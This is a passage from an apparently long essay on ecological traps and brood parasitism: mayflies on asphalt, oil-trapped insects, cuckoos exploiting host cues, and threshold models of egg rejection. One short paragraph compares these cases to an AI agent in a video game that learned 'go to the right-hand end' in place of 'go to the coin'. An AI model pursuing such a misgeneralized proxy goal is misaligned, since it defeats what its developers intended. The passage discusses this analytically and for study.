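Some recent cases are also hard to classify. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, followed 400 nest boxes on 40 farms in southern Québec for ten years. They inferred preference from whether swallows laid in a box and how early they began to build. The swallows preferred farms with plenty of insects in spring, but spring insect abundance was unrelated to breeding success. They also preferred farms with many house sparrows, their main competitors for boxes, and under some circumstances they bred less successfully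 where there were more sparrows. Courtois and colleagues take this as evidence that several mechanisms could produce a trap on farmland, which is a weaker claim than having found one.

The sparrow result may have a simpler explanation. Each farm had ten boxes, and the analysis left out boxes occupied by other species. If sparrows take half the boxes on a farm, a given number of swallows will fill a larger share of the rest, making the farm look more popular with swallows than it is. This is a less obvious form of the problem with inferring preference from density.

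### The three strongest cases

#### Mayflies on asphalt

The mayflies near Budapest meet all three criteria. Kriska and colleagues tested preference with a choice experiment, and theirs was one of only two of the 45 studies to assign treatments at random. The proxy for fitness is very clear because every egg laid on the road dies. Robertson and Hutto classify the road as a severe trap. It reflects light with nearly the same degree and direction of polarization across its whole surface, which can make it much more attractive to a mayfly than a pond or stream.

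The number of mayflies that end up on a road depends partly on where the road runs. *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light* (Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues, 2017) describes a creek-dwelling species, *Ephemera danica*, whose females fly upstream after swarming over the water. Where an asphalt road crosses the creek on a bridge, they can turn and follow the road instead. One bridge could therefore intercept females from a long stretch of creek downstream.

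#### Dragonflies on oil

Crude oil also polarizes light more strongly than water does, and insects that land on it stick and die. In *Dragonflies Find Crude Oil Visually More Attractive than Water*, Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár (1998) set out trays of crude oil and trays of water, counted the insects trapped in each, and measured the brightness and polarization of the light from each tray. They caught a dragonfly, *Sympetrum vulgatum*, and two species of damselfly. Robertson and Hutto report that the insects were drawn to crude and waste oil even when suitable water was nearby. The lakes of oil left by the Gulf War also attracted dragonflies.

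Oil traps the animals that land on it, but water often lets them escape, so part of any difference in catch between the two could come from escapes rather than attraction. A later experiment on flies, described below, avoided this problem by filling every tray with the same oil.

#### Buntings at forest edges

Indigo buntings are small songbirds that like the edges of woods. In the past, they found these edges where storms or fires had opened up the forest, and relatively few predators lived there. Weldon and Haddad (2005) studied buntings in experimental clearings of equal area but different shapes, some with about 50 percent more edge than others. The clearings with more edge attracted older males, which tend to get the territories they want, and those males were more likely to return the following year. Yet buntings in these clearings, and buntings that nested closer to an edge anywhere,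 raised fewer young. Robertson and Hutto think this is probably because cut edges also attract nest predators.

If so, the same feature of the clearing improved the cue and worsened the habitat. The buntings were also the only animals in the three studies that kept part of their fitness, since pairs at the edges still raised some young.

### Why animals prefer more than nature offers

Asphalt and oil are supernormal stimuli, artificial or exaggerated cues that draw a stronger response than natural ones. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous with herring gulls. A hungry gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near its tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

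Gwynne and Rentz (1983) observed a similar mistake on roadsides in Western Australia, where male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, shiny and brown, with small dimples. The bottles were also shiny and brown but far larger, and small bumps in the glass near the base reflected light much as the dimples do. When Gwynne and Rentz put bottles out on the ground, more males arrived. One male kept trying to mate with a bottle while ants bit him. These observations illustrate the mechanism, but the study didn't measure how many matings the population lost this way.

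The most systematic test of a preference beyond the range found in nature used flies whose larvae live in water. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, put oil-filled trays beside five tributaries of the Hudson River in New York State. Natural water polarizes about 30 to 80 percent of the light it reflects. The five kinds of tray polarized 16, 28, 51, 87 and about 99 percent, so the last two exceeded the natural range. The researchers set the trays in rows 5, 10 and 50 metres from the bank and moved them around within each row every 20 minutes, so that no kind of tray had a better position throughout.

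They caught 6,720 flies from 12 families. Seven families were common enough to analyse, and all seven turned up in greater numbers as polarization increased, even beyond the natural range. However, biting midges and long-legged flies came somewhat less often to the most polarizing trays than to the next strongest. The trays ranged from white to black because darker surfaces polarize more, so the experiment couldn't fully separate a preference for polarization from a preference for darkness. Whichever cue they followed, the flies preferred something that no natural water offers.

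Selection can leave a preference open-ended when animals never encounter anything extreme enough for a limit to matter. Suppose a fly could inherit either of two rules. One makes it prefer the surface that polarizes light most strongly, and the other does the same but rejects anything above 80 percent polarization. If nothing in the fly's surroundings exceeds 80 percent, both rules send it to the same places and lead to the same number of offspring, so selection can't favour either one. Which rule the species ends up with then depends on other things, such as which is easier for an eye and a small brain to carry out, and that is probably the rule without a limit.

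This is similar to the coin example in the video game described earlier. In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour, so training couldn't distinguish between them. In both cases, the process that shaped the behaviour may have been very powerful and still have had no influence on behaviour outside the conditions it covered.

A trap can also form without a supernormal cue. The longspurs settled in the introduced vegetation about as readily as on the prairie, and that was enough to lower their breeding success.

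### From one animal to a population

How much a trap reduces a population depends on what share of the animals use it. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose each adult in the good habitat produces 2.2 recruits, meaning young that survive to breed, and each adult in the trap produces 0.6. Suppose also that adults breed once and die. If a share *s* of the adults settle in the trap, the population multiplies each generation by

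$$\text{growth} = 2.2(1 - s) + 0.6s.$$

With half of the adults in the trap, growth is 1.4 and the population still increases. With three quarters in the trap, growth is 1.0, so the population only replaces itself. With nine tenths in the trap, growth is 0.76, and the population shrinks by about a quarter each generation. The loss for each adult in the trap is the same in all three cases, at 1 − 0.6/2.2, or about 73 percent, so growth differs only because the share of adults in the trap differs.

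A deadlier trap lowers the break-even point, but perhaps by less than expected. If the trap produced no recruits, the population would break even with about 55 percent of adults using it. This imaginary population would therefore still grow if fewer than about half of the animals used a trap as deadly as asphalt is to mayfly eggs.

A preference for the worse habitat can do more harm as a population shrinks. In an ordinary landscape, animals with few rivals can all take good sites, so average breeding success rises when the population drops. With a severe trap, it falls. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the trap has room for 900 adults and fills first. A population of 1,800 has half its members in the trap and grows. If a bad winter cuts it to 1,000, 900 of them settle in the trap, and the next generation numbers only 760. All 760 then settle in the trap, and the generation after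 that numbers 456. Below the break-even population of 1,200, the population keeps shrinking, and the good habitat empties because the animals settle in the trap first.

This mechanism helps explain why theorists have been pessimistic. In *When good animals love bad habitats*, Battin (2004) wrote that theory at the time predicted that a trap will usually drive a local population to extinction. He also described the evidence for traps as largely anecdotal.

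Hale, Treml and Swearer extended the question to whole landscapes in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (2015). A metapopulation is a set of local populations linked by animals that move between them. Their simulated landscapes had 3 to 50 habitat patches of different sizes and qualities. Animals were more likely to move to a patch if it was close, large and attractive. The researchers turned some patches into traps by making them up to ten times as attractive and reducing survival or breeding there. They then compared each landscape with an identical one without traps. Of 3,000 combinations of settings, they kept 2,688, dropping those in which the population would have declined without traps or no trap had formed.

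Traps did harm in almost every run. In the median run, they reduced the growth factor by 45 percent, which would lower a growth factor of 1.4 to about 0.77. They also reduced the expected lifetime of the metapopulation by about 15 percent on a logarithmic scale. These medians aren't estimates for real animals. The share of patches that were traps ranged from 10 to 100 percent, so many runs had more traps than good habitat.

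Traps were most dangerous when they made up a large share of the habitat, were highly attractive and greatly reduced fitness, a combination that Hale and colleagues call "triple jeopardy". The traps' attractiveness affected the metapopulation's growth but made little difference to how long it lasted. Lower survival in the traps reduced growth more than lower reproduction did. An earlier model had suggested that migratory songbirds would probably die out locally once traps exceeded 30 percent of the habitat, but Hale and colleagues found no such threshold when patches varied continuously in quality.

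Two results are less intuitive. Animals that travelled further suffered more, possibly because they met more traps, although mobility is usually an advantage in a broken-up landscape. Species with high survival and many young also lost more, because they had more to lose. (This doesn't necessarily make them more likely to die out, since they also recover faster.)

Traps usually had less effect when animals preferred the kind of place where they grew up. Good habitat produces more young, so more animals grow up preferring it. But an animal raised in a poor place may look for another like it. Hale and colleagues mention common loons in Wisconsin, which choose lakes similar in size and acidity to the one they hatched on, even though other lakes produce more and fitter chicks.

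In a few runs, traps helped the population. This mostly happened when a highly attractive patch that reduced fitness only slightly lay in the middle of the landscape and served as a stepping stone between better patches. Positive effects were 19 times as likely when the animals were mobile, the surrounding habitat was good, and there were few traps, each reducing fitness by less than 10 percent. An animal that settles in such a trap still does worse than it could have done, so behavior that lowers an individual's fitness doesn't always harm the population.

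Even before Hale and colleagues added a trap, more than 87 percent of their simulations had low-quality patches that attracted animals simply because the patches were large. They don't count these patches as ecological traps, because neither the cue nor the habitat had changed, and the patches' effects were weak. But the patches show that cues can be imperfect guides to fitness even without rapid change. Rapid change widens the existing gap between cue and fitness, sometimes enormously.

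### Depth and spread without planning

The insects are strong evidence that animals can do serious harm to their own fitness without planning. Nobody has found any sign that a mayfly plans, but a female that lays her eggs on asphalt beside a usable stream loses the whole clutch. A dragonfly stuck in oil loses all the breeding it had left. The size of the loss depends on what happens to the animal after it follows the cue, and oil would be just as deadly to an insect that had planned the trip.

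These are extreme cases, and researchers are more likely to notice a road covered in dying eggs than a hedge in which birds raise slightly fewer chicks. The buntings, longspurs and blackcaps all lost only part of their breeding success. Even dramatic figures can leave the severity of a trap unclear. *When good animals make bad decisions* (Swearer and Hale, 2017) reports work by Valeriya Komyakova on the southern hulafish, a small Australian reef fish. Hulafish were three times as likely to settle on artificial reefs as on natural ones and nine times as likely to die there. If 10 percent die on natural reefs and 90 percent on artificial ones, survival is 89 percent lower on the artificial reefs. If the figures are 1 and 9 percent, it is only 8 percent lower.

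How far a trap's effects spread depends on how common the trap is, how much animals prefer it, and how they search. Swearer and colleagues distinguish two ways marine animals choose a habitat. Some inspect one place at a time and accept the first that is good enough. Larvae that can't feed while drifting become less choosy as time runs out, so they are increasingly likely to accept a trap. Other animals, usually more mobile ones, inspect several places and take the one that looks best. This comparison doesn't require planning, because the animal only compares how the places look and doesn't need to predict what would happen in each.

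For an animal that compares, inspecting more places makes it more likely to encounter a trap. If a share *t* of places are traps, and a trap always looks better than real habitat, an animal that inspects *n* places at random ends up in a trap with probability

$$1 - (1 - t)^n.$$

If one place in ten is a trap, an animal that inspects a single place has a 10 percent chance of choosing a trap. The chance rises to 41 percent if it inspects five places and 65 percent if it inspects ten. These figures assume the worst case, in which traps always look better than good places. Comparing places helps when the better-looking ones really are better. But in the worst case, most animals can end up choosing traps even though traps are uncommon and none of the animals plans.

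Social attraction can also draw animals to worse habitat. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) describes young reef fish that settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there. The adults may have lived there since before the coral died, in which case their presence reflects how good the habitat used to be. If the new arrivals then attract others, the mistake could spread.

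The three strongest cases don't show what share of any whole population ends up in the trap. The mayflies' losses could be negligible for the species where roads are few and much larger where roads follow and cross most of the streams, even though the insect is the same. Because how widespread the losses are depends so heavily on the animals' surroundings, it is difficult to treat mild losses as a property of animals that don't plan.

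Swearer and colleagues point out that people have long made ecological traps on purpose. Octopuses like to shelter in holes, and fishers have caught them by sinking suitably sized pots since at least the third century, judging from a Roman mosaic found in Tunisia. Nobody gains when mayflies land on a road, but fishers gain from catching octopuses, so they have good reason to make more of the pots that work best.

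## Brood parasitism: when another species evolves to exploit the proxy

Fishers learned what octopuses like and made pots to match. Cuckoos also profit from other animals' preferences, but they evolved to do so without having to learn what those preferences are. Cuckoos left more descendants when hosts accepted their eggs and chicks, and over many generations this has produced eggs, calls and laying habits that closely fit the cues their hosts follow.

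Brood parasitism means leaving one's eggs or young for another individual to raise. Some birds occasionally do it to members of their own species (Soler 2026, *Fundamentals of Brood Parasitism*), but others can reproduce no other way. *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds* (Folk 2025) reports that about 1 percent of bird species depend on it entirely, and that this dependence evolved independently seven times, three of them among cuckoos.

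### From laying to fledging

A female common cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999). She visits a nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying her own clutch. She removes one egg, lays one of her own in its place and is gone in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs a day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest.

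The hosts are small songbirds such as reed warblers, pipits and dunnocks. They feed the cuckoo for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight. The depth of loss for that nest is 1, the same as for a mayfly that lays on asphalt. Five weeks of feeding probably also leaves little time for a second brood in the short European summer.

Parasitism rates are usually much lower. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos parasitised 22 percent of the reed warbler nests that Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke followed in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986. The figure for Britain as a whole was 6 percent. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 13 to 26 percent for grey bushchats, the most common host at its study site in Yunnan, China. *Brood parasitism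 and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found common cuckoo eggs in under 1 percent of the nests of two species of bunting over five seasons.

### Hosts that keep some of their young

Chicks of the brown-headed cowbird, the best-known brood parasite in North America, don't evict their nestmates. They are typically larger than the host's own young and hatch earlier, so they get more than their share of the food. The host's losses vary by species and apparently also by place.

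*Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) uses records of dark-eyed juncos nesting at a field station in Virginia. On average, parasitised nests received 1.7 cowbird eggs and lost 1.2 junco eggs to the visiting cowbirds. Researchers left the cowbird in place in 46 nests, and a junco survived to leave the nest in only 5 of them. An earlier study by Wolf had found that 75 percent of juncos fledged from parasitised nests. Parasitism also ranged from more than 20 percent of nests in some years to almost none in others, so a few seasons of data could be very misleading about how much it harms juncos.

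Prothonotary warblers weigh less than half as much as a cowbird, but they can raise some of their own young alongside a cowbird chick. A cowbird host can therefore lose young of its own by abandoning a parasitised nest, whereas a reed warbler with a cuckoo chick has none left in the nest.

### The cues that parasites exploit

The first cue is the egg's appearance. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ. Gray catbirds, for example, use the first egg they lay as a reference. Folk describes very rare cases in which a catbird learns to reject her own blue eggs because someone replaced the first one quickly enough.

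Davies and Brooke put model eggs in reed warbler nests to find out which parts of the cuckoo's routine help its egg get accepted. The warblers were more likely to reject models that didn't resemble their own eggs. They rejected even good copies that appeared before they had begun their own clutch. They also rejected more copies added at dawn, when warblers lay, than copies added in the afternoon, when warblers are more often away. Real cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the host's, and they lay them in the afternoon, after the host has begun its clutch. Cuckoo eggs also tend to be slightly larger and more finely speckled than the host's. Herring gulls prefer model eggs that differ from their own in the same two ways, so a cuckoo's egg might be a mild supernormal stimulus.

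Once the egg hatches, hosts rely instead on the chick's presence in the nest as the cue. Hosts of the common cuckoo seem to accept any chick in the nest, including chicks of other species that researchers put there. Location is a good proxy for parenthood when unrelated young rarely turn up there. Mensah, Freitas and colleagues, in *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding*, mention a poison frog whose males carry their tadpoles to water. In a terrarium, the males also carried unrelated tadpoles that researchers had added, presumably because a male in the wild seldom finds another frog's tadpoles on his territory.

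Reed warblers accept a cuckoo chick because it is in their nest, but the chick needs as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and its size alone doesn't get it that much. When Davies, Kilner and Noble gave reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo, the warblers fed it less than they would have fed a cuckoo. They brought it as much food as a cuckoo gets when a loudspeaker by the nest played the begging calls of either a cuckoo or a whole brood of reed warblers. One reed warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, a whole brood about 3.6 times a second, and a lone cuckoo about 5.6 times a second.

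Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, studied which signals reed warbler parents respond to in their own young and compared the cuckoo chick's display with a warbler brood's. The parents adjust their feeding to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together reflect the chicks' need more accurately than either signal does alone. The cuckoo has only one mouth to show, but it gets as much food as a brood because its exaggerated calling makes up for its weak visual display. Kilner and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting the hosts' sensory predispositions, not by copying a brood's signals.

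No warbler brood combines a single mouth with such rapid calling, yet the parents accept the combination, as if extra calls could make up for missing mouths. Relying on two cues makes them better at feeding their own chicks, but it hasn't protected them against a chick that can exaggerate one cue enough.

Begging is usually an honest signal because it takes energy, may attract predators and takes food from siblings that share the chick's genes. As *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* explains, taking food from nestmates does little harm to a parasite's fitness because it isn't related to any of the host's young. But the same study found that exaggerated calls reduced parental care in an uncommon host. Reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo about as much as an average brood of their own, even though they can work harder for a while if someone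 enlarges the brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo might do worse if it demanded more than its hosts can sustain.

### When it pays to keep a suspicious egg

A host that finds an odd-looking egg can remove it, but the egg may be its own. Suppose rejection saves *s* young if there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest and costs *c* young if there isn't. If the chance of parasitism is *p*, rejection pays on average when

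$$ps > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

With invented values of *s* = 2.5 and *c* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/3, or about 17 percent. A host whose risk is below this threshold should keep the egg, even though it will sometimes raise a cuckoo.

Davies et al. (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept*, used model eggs to measure the costs and put the real threshold for eggs that resemble the warblers' own at 19 to 41 percent. Davies later set out the calculation behind the lower figure. A reed warbler lays four eggs, and a cuckoo replaces one of them. A warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg picks the wrong one 30 percent of the time and ends up with no young. The other 70 percent of the time it removes the right egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. In a clean nest, the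 same 30 percent error rate costs it 1.2 eggs each time. The average number of its own eggs that can still produce young is therefore:

| | Cuckoo's egg in nest | Clean nest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Tries to reject | 1.75 | 3.6 |

So *s* is 1.75 and *c* is 0.4, which gives a threshold of 19 percent. At the British average of 6 percent parasitism, a warbler that keeps every egg ends up with about 3.8 viable eggs on average, and one that tries to reject ends up with about 3.5. At the 22 percent recorded at Wicken Fen in 1985, trying to reject does better, but only by 3.2 eggs to 3.1.

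Reed warblers accepted 97 percent of the model eggs that resembled their own and 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs. When Davies and Brooke put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of the models rose to 56 percent. Rejecting every time would make sense if seeing a cuckoo meant certain parasitism, but cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying in it.

This changes what counts as divergence. A warbler that raises a cuckoo would have done better to throw out that one egg, but it can't reliably tell which egg that is. Selection can favour the rule that works best across all the nests a bird might have, and when parasitism is rare, the best rule available to a bird with the warbler's eyesight and memory is "keep the eggs". A warbler that follows this rule and still ends up with a cuckoo is unlucky rather than an example of divergence.

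Mensah and colleagues similarly argue that biologists shouldn't call misdirected parental care of any kind maladaptive until they have measured how often it happens and how it affects fitness. If rejecting their own young would reduce parents' fitness more than the risk of raising a stranger's, selection should favour parents that discriminate loosely. Misdirected care can even increase fitness. Male sticklebacks steal eggs from rivals' nests and put them in their own, which attracts females, because females prefer to lay where there are already eggs. Mensah and colleagues also suggest starting from the assumption that misdirected behaviour has no effect on fitness. That seems a strange assumption for hosts of the common cuckoo, whose chick kills the whole brood, but they are right that the loss in one nest doesn't show whether the parents' rule is a bad one.

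Recent experiments give mixed support to the idea that hosts adjust their rule to the risk. Li and colleagues added a blue model egg to 18 grey bushchat nests, and only one pair rejected it. In 11 other nests, they first added a white egg, which the bushchats threw out, and then the blue model, which six pairs rejected. The first foreign egg seems to have made the birds more suspicious of the second, but by then they were also further into incubation and had had longer to learn what their own eggs looked like. The experiment also doesn't show how bushchats respond to real cuckoo eggs, which closely resemble their own. Li and colleagues have no record of a bushchat removing one.

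*Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that in another host, the azure-winged magpie, rejection didn't follow the seasonal risk of parasitism. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* reports that how often birds inspected their eggs predicted whether they recognised a foreign one, but not whether they removed it. A host can therefore recognise a foreign egg and still leave it in the nest, perhaps because it is cautious or has difficulty getting the egg out.

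### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

Uncertainty explains the host's acceptance of a cuckoo less well once the egg has hatched. A young cuckoo looks very different from a young reed warbler, yet birds that inspect their eggs closely go on feeding it. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, proposed that the way birds learn could explain this.

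Suppose a bird learns what its young look like from its first brood and afterwards rejects chicks that look different. This works well if the first brood contains only its own chicks. But if there is a cuckoo in the first nest, the cuckoo is the only chick the bird sees. The bird learns to recognize the cuckoo as its own and rejects its real young from then on. Biologists call this mistake misimprinting.

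A simplified calculation, which isn't Lotem's own model, makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a cuckoo parasitises any given brood, *B* the value of a clean brood, and *r* the value of rejecting a cuckoo chick, which is mostly the chance to nest again. Compare the learner with a bird that accepts every chick, and consider their second broods. They do equally well unless one of the two broods is clean and the other parasitised. If the clean brood comes first, the learner correctly rejects the cuckoo and gains *r*. If the cuckoo comes first, the learner rejects its own young and loses *B*. Each order has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the average benefit of learning is

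$$p(1-p)(r-B).$$

A late replacement brood is rarely worth more than a full brood raised on time, so *r* is normally smaller than *B*. Learning is then a net loss at every rate of parasitism, because a higher rate makes both the gain and the loss more common.

Eggs are different because the host's own eggs are in the nest beside the cuckoo's. A bird with a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch learns both kinds as its own. It will accept later cuckoo eggs but won't throw out its own eggs for looking unfamiliar. The same applies to chicks when the host's and the parasite's grow up together, which fits Lotem's observation that hosts discriminate between chicks mostly when the parasite shares the nest with their young.

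Some hosts of evicting cuckoos nevertheless reject cuckoo chicks. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned 40 percent of nests that held a lone chick of their usual parasite, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, and every nest that held a lone chick of an occasional parasite, the shining bronze-cuckoo. They never abandoned a brood of their own. According to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010), this rejection has led Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo to evolve chicks that resemble fairy-wren chicks.

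*Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) discusses two studies in which other Australian hosts, small songbirds called gerygones, went further by picking up live cuckoo chicks in their beaks and dropping them out of the nest. Some did so almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could evict their young. Both samples were small, and in one study the birds sometimes threw out their own chicks by mistake.

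The formula shows how such rejection could be worthwhile. Removing a cuckoo before it evicts the host's eggs or chicks makes *r* much larger, though still not larger than *B*. Avoiding misimprinting matters most, and a bird can do that if it doesn't have to learn from its first brood. Fan-tailed gerygones sometimes eject the cuckoo before any of their own eggs hatch. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* takes this as evidence that they compare the chick with a template in memory, since they have no young of their own in the nest to compare it with. The template's origin is unclear. Grim points out that a host could also reject a cuckoo without recognizing it, by using a clue such as how many chicks are in the nest or how long they have needed care.

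Lotem's argument therefore explains why one way of learning would be dangerous, but it leaves open whether hosts of evicting cuckoos can evolve to reject chicks. Grim doubts that it applies to many real species, partly because even first-time breeders reject foreign eggs in a number of hosts. A bird that must first learn from its own brood shouldn't do that. Grim prefers to explain the rarity of chick rejection by the success of earlier defences. A host that removes most cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so selection has little chance to improve its response to one.

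This explanation fits reed warblers poorly, because they keep 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs and so encounter most of the chicks. But they have little to gain from rejecting a chick that has already destroyed their brood. Fairy-wrens may have more to gain, because Australian breeding seasons can last five months, which leaves time to breed again. Chick rejection may also be more common than it seems, since few studies have followed cuckoo chicks to independence.

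### Has the defence not evolved, or is acceptance the best policy?

Dunnocks are the hardest British case for the threshold argument to explain. They keep the cuckoo eggs laid in their nests, even though those eggs are pale brown with dense spots and their own are plain turquoise. If a dunnock could remove such an obvious egg at little risk to its own, *c* would be close to zero and so would the threshold. With *c* at 0.05 and *s* at 2.5 (invented values again), dunnocks would do better to reject once more than 2 percent of nests were parasitised. They suffer about as much parasitism as hosts that do reject, so on these assumptions they are losing young that they could save.

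Dunnocks may accept cuckoo eggs because of evolutionary lag, meaning that a defence would help but hasn't evolved yet. The mutations may not have arisen, or selection may be slow because few nests are parasitised. Alternatively, acceptance may be an equilibrium, in which the drawbacks of rejecting eggs are large enough that accepting them is the best policy available, or at least no worse than rejection. Dunnocks are acting against their own fitness only if the lag explanation is right.

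The best evidence for lag comes from cowbirds, which spread across North America over the last two hundred years as people cleared the forests. Davies reports an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein that compared grassland and scrub birds, which have long lived with cowbirds, with forest birds that met them recently. The old hosts rejected more eggs. Among them, the species that lost more young to a cowbird also rejected more, as expected if selection had had time to adjust their behaviour. Among the new hosts, rejection was unrelated to these losses.

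Rapid changes in how often hosts reject foreign eggs are less reliable evidence of evolution. As cuckoos became scarcer at Wicken Fen, reed warblers went from rejecting poorly matched model eggs at 75 percent of nests to 25 percent in about a decade. Davies thinks this was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk. Magpies in Spain may also have been adjusting when they rejected more foreign eggs as parasitism by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40 to 60 percent of nests over nine years.

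A model by Takasu and colleagues supports the equilibrium explanation by showing why rejection may stop spreading before every host does it. When all hosts accept cuckoo eggs, cuckoos multiply, and rejecters leave more offspring than accepters. As rejecters become common, cuckoos decline until parasitism falls below the threshold, and accepters then leave more. The population can settle at a mixture of both. Takasu later extended the model to parasites that use many host species. If the hosts that suffer most evolve to reject, the parasite becomes rarer, and the remaining hosts may never face enough parasitism to evolve rejection too.

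Physical limits can have a similar effect. Cowbird eggs have thick shells, so a bird with a small bill may be unable to remove one and have to either desert the nest or accept the egg. Yellow warblers often build a new nest on top of the parasitised clutch, but Folk explains that they become more likely to accept another cowbird egg later in the season, when starting a new clutch is worth less.

Comparing cuckoo hosts with cowbird hosts doesn't settle the dispute. Davies classified species by how often they rejected model eggs that didn't match their own. Species that rejected no more than about a quarter of them made up 53 percent of 51 cowbird hosts but only 26 percent of 58 cuckoo hosts. Intermediate rejection rates were also less common among cowbird hosts. Lag could explain this, since more cowbird hosts are new to parasitism and heavier parasitism would spread rejection quickly once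 it appeared. But Takasu's model for parasites with many hosts predicts the same split between accepters and rejecters. Davies's conclusion that both situations occur in nature is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which one applies to a particular species such as the dunnock. He suggests comparing the genetic lines of cuckoos that specialise in different hosts. If lag is important, the youngest lines should have the least discriminating hosts and lay eggs that match the hosts' eggs least well.

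### Cowbirds that punish rejection

The parasite might also make acceptance the better choice by destroying the nests of hosts that reject its eggs. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. It could work for cowbirds, whose hosts can still raise some of their own young, but not for the common cuckoo, because a host that accepts its egg loses the whole brood anyway.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested whether cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are rejected, using prothonotary warblers in southern Illinois. They put nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators out and controlled whether cowbirds could get in. These warblers don't reject cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs themselves.

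Cowbirds apparently destroyed 56 percent of the 46 accessible nests from which researchers had removed a cowbird egg, but only 6 percent of the 32 accessible nests where the egg stayed. When the researchers removed the egg and shut cowbirds out, no nests failed this way. Nests that lost the egg but remained accessible to cowbirds produced 60 percent fewer warblers than nests where the egg stayed.

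Retaliation made the threshold's *s* negative. Hosts that rejected an egg raised fewer young of their own even when the nest did contain a cowbird egg, so no rate of parasitism would have made rejection worthwhile. Nesting again didn't help much either, because cowbirds parasitised 85 percent of the replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson could follow. Cowbirds also seem to have destroyed 20 percent of accessible nests that had never held one of their eggs. They may do this to make hosts lay again at a convenient time, which biologists call farming.

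The experiment's main limits are that it measured single nests, not whole seasons, and that nest boxes may be much easier for a cowbird to find and check than hidden natural nests. Turner and colleagues found the opposite pattern in juncos. Researchers at the Virginia station had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests over the years, and these nests were more successful than the 46 in which the cowbird stayed. The removals weren't part of a designed experiment, but the result makes it unlikely that cowbirds punish rejection everywhere. Retaliation may depend on the host, the place or the individual cowbird. Cowbird retaliation can't account for the dunnock, whose parasite is the common cuckoo.

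### Selection on the cuckoo

Neither bird needs to plan in these cases. A cuckoo chick that evicts its nestmates is a few hours old and can't see them. The strong optimization comes from selection on the parasite's lineage, which has closely fitted cuckoos to the defences of particular hosts. Common cuckoos in Europe lay at least 15 types of egg, and each female tends to favour one host species. Cuckoo eggs generally match the host's well where the host rejects odd eggs. Dunnocks don't reject any, and the cuckoos that use their nests haven't evolved blue eggs to match the dunnocks' own.

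Selection also acts on hosts. Birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs, so rejection in other species probably evolved as a defence against parasites. But selection is stronger on cuckoos, because every young cuckoo has to get past a host. A flaw in a cuckoo's egg or call can therefore matter in every generation. Where only about 6 percent of reed warbler nests are parasitised, most warblers could have flawed defences and never lose a brood to a cuckoo.

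Hosts can still evolve defences that work for a time. The cuckoo-finch parasitises the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African songbird. Each female prinia lays eggs with her own colour and pattern, and Folk reports that the eggs of both species became measurably more varied over just forty years. Some prinias now lay olive-green eggs that no cuckoo-finch has matched. This gives them an advantage for now, but it also favours the first cuckoo-finch that lays a similar egg, so the defence can stop working because it succeeded. Mayflies that evolved to avoid asphalt would stay safe from it, because asphalt never changes in response to them.

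Strong selection on the parasite doesn't necessarily increase the host's losses. Cowbirds depend on their hosts as completely as cuckoos do, yet some of their hosts raise young of their own alongside the parasite. Selection favours whatever gets the parasite's chick raised, whether or not that kills the host's brood. Even a very effective cuckoo may not reach most of the host population. Each cuckoo needs a pair of hosts to itself, and if cuckoos became common enough, parasitism would rise above the threshold at which rejection benefits the host.

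## What corrects the error: learning and evolution

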